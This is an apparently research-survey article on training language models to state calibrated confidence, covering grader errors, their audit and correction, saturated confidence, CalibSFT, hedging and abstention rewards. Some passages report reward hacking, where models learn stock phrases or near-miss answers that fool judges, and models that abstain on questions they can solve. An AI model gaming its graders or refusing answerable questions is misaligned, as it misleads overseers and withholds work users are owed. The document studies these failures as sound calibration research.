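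In the pilot study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed Qwen3-8B answered questions from three datasets and stated a confidence for each answer. An exact-match grader labeled an answer correct only if it matched a listed reference. Feng and colleagues used these labels to fit several corrections to the confidences and to choose the version with the lowest Brier score for each of the six combinations of model and dataset. They chose a corrected version in four combinations and a constant confidence in the other two.

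Human annotators then labelled the held-out answers and could judge 141 of them right or wrong. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The chosen versions beat the models' raw confidence by 0.239 Brier points when scored with the exact-match labels, but were 0.103 points worse when scored with the human labels (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166).

One of the two constants made DeepSeek's Brier score much worse on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. By human labels, the score was 0.302 with the constant and 0.083 with raw confidence. On the trivia set, the constant scored slightly better than raw confidence, at 0.004 against 0.041. A constant can score that low on 25 answers only if all of them were right, so there were no wrong answers that an informative confidence could have distinguished from right ones.

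At a threshold of 0.8, a user of the chosen versions would have accepted 57.4 fewer right answers per 100 questions and only 7.8 fewer wrong ones. If each wrong answer loses 4 points, this lowers the user's score by about 0.26 points per question. At a threshold of 0.9, the chosen versions scored higher, but that result depended on 19 answers whose raw confidence was exactly 0.9.

The effect was much weaker when Feng and colleagues repeated the procedure on 255 new questions and chose one version for all the combinations. That version looked 0.121 better under exact match but 0.017 worse under human labels, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.060 for the latter. The interval excludes zero only if "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer. The evidence for the large reversal therefore comes from a small pilot. The identity itself is exact, and because RLCR subtracts the same squared error, the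 identity also describes how the reward changes when the grader rejects a right answer.

### Training on wrong labels

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a model, Laya, on deliberately corrupted labels. Laya reads a message and a multiple-choice question, such as which department should handle a ticket, and gives a probability for each option. Khan and Misri replaced some of the answers in the 2,818 training examples with wrong ones, either chosen at random or the option that models trained on the original labels most often confuse with the right one. The 1,065 test examples kept their original labels.

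| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 points | 7.0 |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | −4.6 points | 6.4 |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | −12.3 points | 13.1 |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | −24.3 points | 24.4 |
| 20%, with the confusable option | 79.4% | −7.2 points | 8.9 |

When 10% of the correctness labels were wrong, accuracy and ECE barely changed. The model nevertheless went from overconfident to underconfident, a shift that a developer who looked only at ECE would have missed.

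The drop in confidence roughly fits the formula. Mean confidence was 93.5% with clean labels. Multiplying that by 0.6 for the run with 40% wrong labels gives about 56%, and the actual figure was 53.8%. Confusable errors lowered confidence to roughly 72%, about as much as random errors at the same rate. The gap between accuracy and confidence was smaller with confusable errors because accuracy fell further.

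The study is only indirect evidence about language models trained with a reward for their stated confidence. Laya is a classifier that writes no text, and Khan and Misri trained it on labelled examples without such a reward. Each noisy run used a single random seed. The wrong labels affected the training itself, and the training program then rescaled the probabilities on a sample with the same share of wrong labels. Khan and Misri did not test these two effects separately.

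No published study seems to have put wrong correctness labels into a language model's confidence training and then measured its stated confidence against true labels. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest. It added a little random noise to the confidence values that a model learned to copy. Discrimination was the same within error (area under the curve 0.76 with noise, 0.77 without), and on one dataset the noise increased the number of different values the model used from 12 to 81. But false rejections all push the target down, so they don't cancel out as small random changes can.

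*IntroConformal* (2026) studies how to choose a threshold rather than how to train confidence, but it suggests how label errors can affect users. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels used to set an acceptance threshold for a vision-language model's claims. The threshold rose only from 0.940 to 0.964, but abstention rose from 25% to 77%. Errors among the accepted claims fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, far under the permitted 10%, so the system was rejecting many claims it could safely have kept.

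### Which way graders err

When programs that compare an answer with a reference make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. In studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99% of the mathematics answers these programs accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of all correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. A program's settings can matter as much as its method. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, which were all exactly equivalent to the reference.

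Language models used as judges are often too lenient, but there are many exceptions. The table applies the formula for $q$ to six graders. The first three rows come from Gupta and Joshi's survey and the others from Feng and colleagues. For graders that give partial credit, the error rates are average amounts of credit. The values in the last three columns are rough estimates because they are calculated as if errors were spread evenly across all questions.

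| Grader | Rejects right answers | Accepts wrong answers | 0.9 becomes | 0.3 becomes | Resolution kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 10.4% | 0% | 0.81 | 0.27 | 80% |
| Language model as judge, mathematics | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.79 | 0.49 | 25% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.55 | 0.20 | 35% |
| Exact match, short factual answers | 41.7% | 0% | 0.52 | 0.17 | 34% |
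| BEM, a model trained to spot equivalent answers | 15.3% | 39.5% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 20% |
| Language model with a reference list | 19.8% | 2.7% | 0.72 | 0.26 | 60% |

The judge in the last row is strict because its reference list is incomplete. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers that the dataset marked wrong were factually right. A better judge given only the same list will repeat many of those errors.

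Developers use language models as judges in training as well as in tests. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took their training rewards from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct but evaluated with a different model, gpt-oss-20b, so that a model that had learned to exploit the first judge's errors would not automatically score well. This is a sensible precaution, but both judges received the reference answer, so a wrong or incomplete reference could cause both to mislabel answers. Damani and colleagues trained a model with RLCR on HotpotQA and labeled its answers by exact match, so the confidence it learned there is strictly an estimate of the chance that its answer matches the reference string.

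### When lenient graders raise confidence

When a grader accepts some wrong answers, low confidences rise the most. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.2$, the reports in the example become 0.92 and 0.44. A user whose threshold is 0.4 would then accept the hard answers, of which only 30% are right. The hard answers would pass a threshold of 0.8 only if the grader accepted more than 71% of wrong answers.

Error rates that high can arise if the model learns what fools the judge. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols or stock phrases that open a line of reasoning made Llama-3-70B accept wrong responses 80.6% of the time on average, and made Qwen2.5-72B do so 66.8% of the time. In one training run against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Under a reward like RLCR's, such a model would score highest by stating nearly 100% confidence in these empty responses,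 and it would be almost perfectly calibrated against the judge's labels.

The grader's false acceptance rate can therefore change as the model's answers change. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes arithmetic training in which the checker accepted some wrong answers close to the true one. As the models learned to produce such answers, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose toward 100%. The paper warns against judging a checker by its average error rate at the start of training.

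Wrong reference answers can have the same effect if they match the model's usual mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced the references with a model's own wrong answers. Average training reward was 149% higher than with clean data, and the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of how varied they are, was 9% lower. The paper did not measure stated confidence, but a calibration reward based on such labels would encourage a model to be more confident in its errors.

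### Auditing the grader

The first remedy is to have people label a sample of answers and measure the two error rates separately. The overall rate of agreement with the human labels is not enough, because the same number of errors can lower or raise confidence depending on their type.

The auditor's sample has to include both accepted and rejected answers. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are right and the grader rejects 120 of those along with all 400 wrong ones. An auditor who looks only at the 520 rejections finds that 23% of them are right, but the formula uses the share of right answers that were rejected, which is 120 out of 600, or 20%. Measuring a rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 right answers. To see whether the errors damage the ranking, the auditor also has to compare the rates across subjects, difficulty levels and types of answer.

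To save their annotators' time, Feng and colleagues had them label only 400 of the 998 answers. These were all 167 on which the team's own grader disagreed with at least one of three language-model judges, and a random 233 of the other 831. They weighted the results to represent the whole set. Human labels are not perfect either. The two annotators disagreed on 44 of the 400 answers, and a third person decided those cases.

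An audit can find a grader's errors about the form of an answer without human reviewers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes rewriting a reference answer in a way that provably keeps its meaning. If the grader rejects the rewrite, that is a false rejection. If it accepts a rewrite that changes the meaning, that is a false acceptance. This test can't detect a wrong reference answer because it assumes the reference is correct.

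Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a grader without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

### Repairing the grader

Once an audit has located the errors, developers can fix them at the source. When reference answers were wrong, correcting them was the only remedy that worked in Gupta and Joshi's survey. To reduce false rejections, a developer can have a second grader recheck only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. TinyV, which uses a small language model as the second grader, raised accuracy after training by 2.6 to 2.8 points, while each training step took 6% longer. Its developers did not report how often the second grader accepts wrong answers.

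Feng and colleagues' own grader, FactForm, is for short factual answers. It works as follows:

1. A language model sees only the question and writes up to three Wikipedia searches. A second call condenses the results into a short factual note. The answer plays no part in this, so it cannot influence the evidence.
2. A judge compares the answer with the reference list. A match scores 1, and the note is not needed.
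3. If there is no match, the note decides: 1 if it supports the answer and 0 if it contradicts it.
4. If the note doesn't settle the matter, an incomplete or less precise answer gets partial credit. For any other answer, the judge's own knowledge determines the score.
5. A false statement about the very thing the question asks cuts the score to a quarter. The final score also gives a 10% weight to the judge's overall estimate that the answer is right.

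On new answers, FactForm rejected 8.2% of the right ones and accepted 7.3% of the wrong ones, counting partial credit. At these error rates, the formula would lower 0.9 to 0.83 and raise 0.3 to 0.33, so the easy answers would just clear a threshold of 0.8. Grading an answer twice cost about a third of a cent, roughly four times as much as using an ordinary judge.

FactForm's advantage comes from cases where the reference answers are incomplete. On answers that the dataset had marked right, a simple judge with the reference list was more accurate. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek as the underlying model, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of the other judges. In a separate test of choosing among four confidence rules, FactForm chose one slightly worse than the best, as did six of the eight other graders. The remaining two, exact match and a similar word-overlap score, chose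 the constant-confidence rule, which worsened the Brier score by 0.042. Feng and colleagues tested FactForm for evaluation, not as a source of training rewards.

### Correcting for the errors that remain

If the remaining errors are roughly uniform, the formula can run backwards:

$$p = \frac{q-b}{1-a-b}.$$

In the example, dividing the reported confidence of 0.72 by 0.8 recovers the true probability of 0.9. A user who knows the error rates could instead leave the reports unchanged and lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.64. A developer can also make the correction during training by replacing each label $s$ with $(s-b)/(1-a-b)$ in the Brier penalty. An accepted answer then counts as 1.25 and a rejected one as 0. These values average 0.9 on the easy questions, so the best report is the true probability.

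The corrected values are only as accurate as the estimated rates. If the true value of $a$ is 0.20 but the audit gives 0.15, the correction turns 0.72 into 0.85. If the audit gives 0.25, the result is 0.96. The same error in the estimates matters more as $1-a-b$ shrinks. For the mathematics judge in the table, dividing by about 0.5 doubles any error in $q$.

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, applied this correction to the accuracy in each confidence bin. The correction requires only an average error rate for each bin, so there is no need to identify which labels are wrong. On medical image classifiers with noisy labels, it calibrated models about as well as clean labels would have allowed, while ordinary temperature scaling on the same labels could leave a model worse calibrated than before. Penso did not test language models.

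Gupta and Joshi also describe a "forward" correction for correctness rewards that needs only the false rejection rate. A developer can estimate this rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small second grader. With real graders, the correction improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 points. It changes which answers training reinforces, but the confidence target also depends on $b$, so the false rejection rate alone is enough only if the grader almost never accepts a wrong answer.

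These corrections can restore a ranking that uneven errors have damaged only if the developer knows the error rates for each kind of question. In the example with two kinds of easy question, a single pair of rates would rescale 0.27 and 0.3 but leave them in the wrong order. The forward correction also failed on wrong references that matched the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers gave it the true error rates.

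Similar corrections exist for test results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a human-labelled sample to correct a judge's estimate of accuracy and compute a confidence interval. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against using the same judge error rates for two models. If the judge's error rates differ between the models, the corrected comparison can favour the wrong one with high confidence. Confidence training may change how a model words its answers, so a developer who compares the model before and after training needs a labelled sample from each version.

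## Models that give nearly every answer the same confidence

A model can give nearly every answer the same confidence even when it was trained with a sound reward and accurate correctness labels. The reward determines which confidence report is best, but reinforcement learning can only compare reports that the model produces. If the model writes "95%" after almost every answer, training has few low-confidence rollouts to reward.

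### Confidence before training

Wang and colleagues call the distribution of a model's stated confidence before reinforcement learning its "confidence prior". They gave about 37,000 mathematics problems to three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and sampled ten responses to each problem. Each model used a few high confidence values for most of its responses, including wrong ones, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

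Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested seven small models on 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of answers came with a confidence of at least 95%, and two models never went below 50%. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so the few lower values carried some information, but a user who rejected every answer below 95% would still accept more than nine in ten. The study always used the models' most likely response and tried only one bare prompt, so a more detailed prompt might produce better confidence. Averaged over the seven models, confidence varied with question difficulty (correlation 0.50), which suggests that the models had information that was mostly missing from their individual reports.

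In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on three datasets. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the three most frequent confidence values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of responses. Confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a scale of 0 to 20, after allowing for differences in accuracy. Models still preferred round numbers when the scale had unusual endpoints.

### Why training rarely reaches low values

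Suppose a model has written an answer with probability $p$ of being right, and now chooses among $K$ confidence values $c_1, \dots, c_K$. It gives each value a score $\eta_i$, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}.$$

The answer is already fixed, so only RLCR's Brier penalty depends on this choice. The expected reward from value $c_i$ is

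$$u_i = -p(1-p) - (c_i-p)^2,$$

and the average over the model's choices is $J = \sum_j \pi_j u_j$. Raising one logit makes that value more likely and all the others less likely. The derivative of $\pi_j$ with respect to $\eta_i$ is $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ when $j = i$ and $-\pi_i\pi_j$ otherwise. Substituting these into the derivative of $J$ gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i u_i - \pi_i\sum_j \pi_j u_j = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

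The term in brackets is the advantage of value $i$ over the model's current average. Training multiplies that advantage by the probability of sampling the value, so a rare value gets only a small update even if it is much better.

For example, suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model reports 0.95 in 98% of samples and 0.30 in the other 2%. The expected reward is −0.6325 for reporting 0.95 and −0.21 for reporting 0.30. The reward for 0.30 is 0.414 above the average of −0.624, so its gradient is 0.02 × 0.414 = 0.0083. If the model used the two values equally often, the gradient would be 0.106, almost 13 times as large. With a step size of 1, the model needs roughly 70 updates to go from reporting 0.30 in 2% of samples to reporting it in half of them, but only 8 if it starts from 20%.

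Sampling makes this worse. With eight rollouts per question, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the chance that none contains the value sampled 2% of the time is $0.98^8$, or 85%. With the 32 rollouts that Damani and colleagues used, the chance falls to 52%. When the value is missing, every rollout in the group has the same confidence, so comparing their rewards cannot show that a lower number would have been better.

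This calculation treats each logit as a separate quantity. A real model computes its logits from shared weights, so lowering confidence on one answer can lower it on similar answers too, and learning may be faster than the formula suggests. The formula doesn't change which report is best, so it can explain why a run may end before the model reaches that report, but not why the model could never reach it. Most of the models concentrated their confidence reports less than the example does. After RLCR, the most common value accounted for about a third of responses on mathematics tests, and the top three for about two thirds. The model regularly used several values, but they were mostly high.

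The Brier score penalizes a narrow range of confidence values. If the nearest value the model uses is a distance $d$ from an answer's true probability of being right, its expected Brier score on that answer is at least $d^2$ worse than the best possible. For example, if a model never reports less than 0.8, its expected score is at least 0.25 worse on an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

### Confidence that hardly follows difficulty

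After RLCR training, Wang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B solved 90.80% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 51.75% of those in the harder MinervaMath. Accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, but mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower, at about 75% compared with about 84%. That left mean confidence on MinervaMath 23.0 points above accuracy. They write the 9.7 as a percentage, but it can't be a relative fall. If it were, mean confidence on MATH-500 would have been 8.0 points below accuracy, and expected calibration error (ECE), which is at least as large as that gap, could not have been as low as the 7.53 points they report.

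The model was somewhat underconfident on the easier problems and very overconfident on the harder ones. Its confidence fell on the harder problems, but only about a quarter as much as its accuracy did.

### Whether RLCR improved discrimination

Wang and colleagues' results appear to conflict on whether training lowers AUROC. In their training curves for RLCR and two similar methods, ECE fell from 23.8–25.8 to 7.8–14.2, but AUROC also fell, from 70.8–73.5 to 64.1–68.0 (both scores are multiplied by 100). On the final mathematics tests, however, RLCR's average AUROC was 82.36, compared with 71.90 for the untrained model.

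The test figure averages eight benchmarks, each with its full range of easy and hard questions. The training runs that produced the curves used dynamic sampling, which discards any question whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. Wang and colleagues don't explain the conflict, but this filter is a likely cause if the curves cover only the remaining questions.

Suppose a model always solves a third of the questions, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. It reports confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively, whether or not the particular answer is right. Over all the questions, AUROC is about 0.94. If the training program removes the questions the model always or never solves, every remaining answer has a confidence of 0.7 and AUROC is 0.5. The first AUROC mostly measures whether the model recognises difficult questions, and the second measures whether it can tell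 its right answers from its wrong ones on the same question. As training improves accuracy, more of the easier questions may drop out, which could lower AUROC further.

The test gains were uneven. AUROC rose from 76.08 to 94.10 on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 65.22 to 76.45 on MATH-500, but only from 60.84 to 61.57 on MinervaMath. Average AUROC also rose from 65.71 to 69.38 on eight sets of general questions, which differed from the mathematics training data. Three repeated runs gave nearly the same averages. These results suggest that Brier rewards can improve discrimination.

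*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer counterexample. Its reward is $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is RLCR's reward written out case by case. Training with this reward reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, with accuracy nearly unchanged at 35.8%. Always reporting 35.8% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the model must have learned more than its base rate. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers also widened.

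Other results for RLCR were more modest. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports average AUROCs of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68 for Llama, Qwen and Mistral models after RLCR. The study measured the untrained models' confidence by agreement among sampled answers rather than by a stated number, so we can't tell from the comparison whether RLCR improved stated confidence. The trained Llama model also gave different confidences to responses with the same meaning, so a wider spread of numbers can come from noise as well as from knowledge.

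### CalibSFT

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given text, so it can practise low confidence values that it would rarely sample on its own. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training question and grade them. Let $q$ be the share that are right.
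2. Replace the confidence in each response with a target that mixes this success rate with the response's own correctness label $z$: $c^* = 0.5\,q + 0.5\,z$.
3. Draw the same number of responses for every target value.
4. Fine-tune the model on the confidence in all these responses, but on the reasoning and answer only where the answer is right.

The equal mix sets each answer's confidence target to the average of the model's success rate on the question and the answer's label, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question in 40 of 50 attempts, its right answers get a target of 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.4. The average target is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, the same as the success rate. The success rate alone would give every answer to a question the same target, but with the equal mix, every right answer has a higher target than every wrong one, even across questions.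 In a smaller comparison, the equal mix gave an AUROC of 79.68, against 73.29 for the success rate alone and 68.10 for the labels alone.

The third step is necessary because 61% of the original targets were exactly 0 or 1, from questions the model always failed or always solved. After balancing, 100 target values had 349 examples each. The fourth step trains the model to report low confidence on wrong answers without training it on their faulty reasoning. When the researchers trained confidence on right answers only, AUROC fell from 79.93 to 77.58 and ECE rose from 14.23 to 16.98.

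In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) sampled ten answers per trivia question from Gemma 3 4B and set the confidence target for each question by the number of correct answers. The original plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so nearly all the targets were high. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When he restored the other questions, AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model with shuffled targets scored 0.501.

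The improved model still almost always gave a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time and answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so the two values were poorly calibrated but informative. This was an exploratory result after the planned experiment had failed, and the model's accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Still, it shows that using only a few values is harmful only if they fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

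Wang and colleagues added CalibSFT to five reinforcement learning methods. Besides RLCR, they used ReDoubt, which trains correctness first and confidence in a separate, later stage; CoCA, which has the model state its confidence before answering; DCPO, Ma and colleagues' method with separate training signals for reasoning and confidence; and C3RL, which also rewards agreement with a reference accuracy. The table gives each result without CalibSFT, then with it. The second column shows the share of responses to mathematics questions that used one of the model's three most common confidence values.

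| Method | Top three values | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, general | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 67.74% → 20.57% | 82.36 → 86.32 | 14.46 → 8.59 | 69.38 → 71.31 | 31.17 → 18.20 |
| ReDoubt | 92.47% → 23.64% | 81.05 → 86.99 | 16.94 → 14.28 | 69.88 → 73.93 | 23.98 → 18.89 |
| CoCA | 77.38% → 30.12% | 80.66 → 85.63 | 19.95 → 18.51 | 66.79 → 71.22 | 24.12 → 18.89 |
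| DCPO | 80.94% → 41.93% | 78.21 → 85.08 | 12.16 → 10.39 | 68.13 → 72.75 | 32.41 → 17.31 |
| C3RL | 96.46% → 70.97% | 68.36 → 79.70 | 28.06 → 14.35 | 62.19 → 63.03 | 48.00 → 17.38 |

All five methods improved on every measure in the table, and average accuracy rose slightly. C3RL's confidence scores were the most concentrated, and it was the only method whose AUROC on mathematics before CalibSFT was below the untrained model's. It also used a coarser scale, from 0 to 9, so the concentration may not fully explain its lower AUROC.

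In DCPO's results on DROP, a reading comprehension test, a model with uninformative confidence scored well on calibration. Without CalibSFT, accuracy was 83.45% and ECE only 2.30, but AUROC was 59.34. The Brier score was 0.1325, barely better than the 0.138 a model would get by always reporting 83.45% confidence. CalibSFT raised AUROC to 75.92, but ECE rose to 13.64 and the Brier score to 0.1654. A developer choosing between the two versions by ECE or Brier score would keep the less informative one, even though the CalibSFT version needs only recalibration.

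The researchers also tested a system that passed uncertain mathematics questions to a stronger model. They used half the questions to set each threshold, limiting how much accuracy the system could lose compared with sending every question to the stronger model. Without CalibSFT, raising the limit from 1 to 2 percentage points did not change the share of questions passed on, which stayed at 98.7% with CoCA and 82.9% with DCPO. With so few confidence values, there was probably no useful threshold between the two limits. With CalibSFT, raising the limit reduced the share from 71.7% to 51.2% for CoCA and from 77.4% to 33.3% for DCPO.

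CalibSFT is much less effective without the reinforcement learning that follows it. On the general questions, it reduced ECE from 46.94 to 25.49 but also lowered AUROC from 65.71 to 61.20. The model had learned a wider range of confidence on mathematics and did not apply it well elsewhere. CalibSFT also worsened confidence that was already well calibrated. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the untrained model solved 94.39% of the time, ECE rose from 3.35 to 30.61. Balancing may have contributed, since half the balanced examples were wrong answers with targets below 0.5. RLCR then brought ECE down to 2.81.

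Balancing did not improve discrimination at the fine-tuning stage either. The version without balancing had a slightly higher AUROC, 81.74 against 79.92, but gave one of just three confidence values in 92.25% of its responses. Balancing is meant to give reinforcement learning more values to compare, and this test ended before that stage.

Serious errors remained after both stages. On Natural Questions, the model trained with CalibSFT and RLCR was right 23.80% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.264, worse than the 0.181 it would have scored by always reporting that base rate as its confidence. The method also takes a lot of computing. Sampling 50 responses per question took about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 for a 200-step RLCR run, though a developer can reuse the responses for later runs. Sampling ten responses took about 32. Wang and colleagues don't compare CalibSFT with a longer RLCR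 run that uses the same amount of computing.

### The same hedge for every answer

Words are a coarser scale than numbers, so models can hide differences in confidence behind them more easily. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR to state "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, which they scored as 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75:

| Three-word scale | RLCR | RLCR with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, mathematics | 73.56 | 79.58 |
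| ECE, mathematics | 17.71 | 15.90 |
| AUROC, general | 64.20 | 67.73 |
| ECE, general | 24.06 | 20.31 |

With two-decimal numbers, the same comparison gave AUROCs of 81.81 and 86.32 on mathematics, so using words lost information both times. ECE is harder to interpret here because it depends on the numbers the researchers assigned to the words. A model that was right 95% of the time and always reported "high" would have an ECE of 20 because "high" counts as 0.75. AUROC doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the words.

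In ordinary conversation, models can choose from many more phrases to express confidence, but they can still hedge every answer alike. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) warns against this. Saying "I think" before every answer is no more useful to users choosing between answers than never hedging.

Current models are usually closer to never hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models answered without a request to state their confidence, and 75.3% of their wrong answers had no hedge. They hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. If the only distinction is between hedged and unhedged answers, AUROC is one half plus half the difference between these rates:

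$$0.5 + \tfrac12(0.247 - 0.111) = 0.568.$$

The study reports 0.56 for a scale with three levels. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but most wrong answers contained no hedge. This was also true of a common kind of guess, in which a question left out what it was about and the model had to assume something. Wrong answers to these questions contained a hedge 27.3% of the time, against 22.3% for wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

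A model may also use different hedges for the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They allowed for a model using "perhaps" differently from people but consistently. For each sentence, they sampled more responses to the same question and measured the share that did not contradict the sentence. They took the average share across all sentences with a given hedge as the model's internal confidence for that hedge.

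Average confidence was similar across hedges, even though confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of these averages was about 8% of their mean for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 29% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of this agreement came from counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. Without it, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B. For many models, then, the presence of a hedge is more informative than its wording.

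Liu and Cohan measured whether a model would repeat a claim, not whether the claim was true. Yona and colleagues recommend matching hedges to this kind of internal confidence, and they call the match faithful uncertainty. They accept that a model will then state mistakes without a hedge if it makes them consistently. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes one way to train a model to do this, by estimating its confidence in each claim from its own sampled responses, inserting a hedge of matching strength, and fine-tuning on the result. This gives the model different hedges to learn from, but the hedges can separate right claims from wrong ones only as well as repeated sampling does.

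Readers also differ somewhat in how they interpret hedges. In an example from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people gave confidence ratings from 45 to 65 out of 100 to a statement that began "If I recall correctly" and used "might". Even a model that hedged consistently could not reliably convey small differences in confidence with hedges.

Asking for words instead of numbers doesn't solve saturated confidence. Cacioli gave his seven small models ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five of the models then answered fewer than 5% of the trivia questions correctly, apparently because the prompt disrupted their answers. None of the seven passed his test for usable confidence in this format, though that particular prompt may be at fault.

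### Lowering all the confidences together

When a model is overconfident nearly everywhere, the simplest correction is to lower every confidence after training. Suppose mean confidence exceeds accuracy by $d$, and a developer subtracts $d$ from each report. If no report falls below zero, the new Brier score is

$$\frac1N\sum_i (c_i - d - z_i)^2 = \frac1N\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2 - d^2,$$

because the errors $c_i - z_i$ average $d$. If every report was the same to begin with, the result is just the base rate, and AUROC stays at 0.5. As Cacioli notes of his saturated models, rescaling cannot recover differences that a model never expressed.

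Some methods instead lower confidence by changing the model's internal activity. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, identified a small set of components that raise stated confidence when the model's answer is wrong. They tried suppressing these components in two ways. Steering subtracts the same amount from a component's activity for every answer, so the activity still differs between answers. Mean ablation replaces the activity with a fixed average, which removes those differences.

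For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, mean ablation reduced ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. But if the model was overconfident at every level, subtracting 0.57 from each report would account for $0.57^2 = 0.325$ of the 0.334 improvement in the Brier score, ignoring any reports that would become negative. Moderate steering left a higher ECE than mean ablation, at 0.063, but a better Brier score, at 0.146. Both changes took effect after the model had given its answers, so the base rate was the same. By Murphy's formula, mean ablation must therefore have left less resolution than steering, and a developer who chose by ECE alone would pick the setting that discarded more information.

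Lowering every confidence score by the same amount can still help when the scores already rank answers well, but the right amount depends on the questions. Wang and colleagues' RLCR model was about 23 points overconfident on MinervaMath and about 6 points underconfident on MATH-500. Subtracting 23 points from every score would correct the average on MinervaMath but leave the model about 29 points underconfident on MATH-500.

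## Models that learn to abstain on nearly everything

A model can also avoid confident errors by declining to answer. To encourage this, developers often give 1 point for a right answer, take away $L$ points for a wrong one and give 0 for abstaining. A user deciding whether to accept an answer faces the same payoffs, so the same rule applies to the model. It should answer when its probability $p$ of being right is above $L/(1+L)$ and abstain below it. The threshold is 0.5 for $L = 1$, about 0.82 for $L = 4.5$ and 0.9 for $L = 9$. C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input. Yet models trained with this reward sometimes abstain on nearly every question, including many they can solve.

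### Justified and unjustified abstention

Some questions can't be answered, such as the example in *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) of a problem that asks for $x^2 + y$ but never defines $y$. On such questions, their training gives a model 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly naming the missing information. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" loses a point. They report the refusal rate on unanswerable questions separately from the rate on answerable ones, which they call the false-unknown rate.

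The false-unknown rate still combines two cases. In one, the question has an answer but the model would probably get it wrong, so the threshold rule favours abstaining. In the other, the model can solve the question but declines it anyway. To separate them, an evaluator has to make the model answer and check how often it is right. The distinction also matters for the reward, because under Liang and colleagues' scheme a guess always gets a higher reward than "I don't know" on a question that the model recognises as answerable, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

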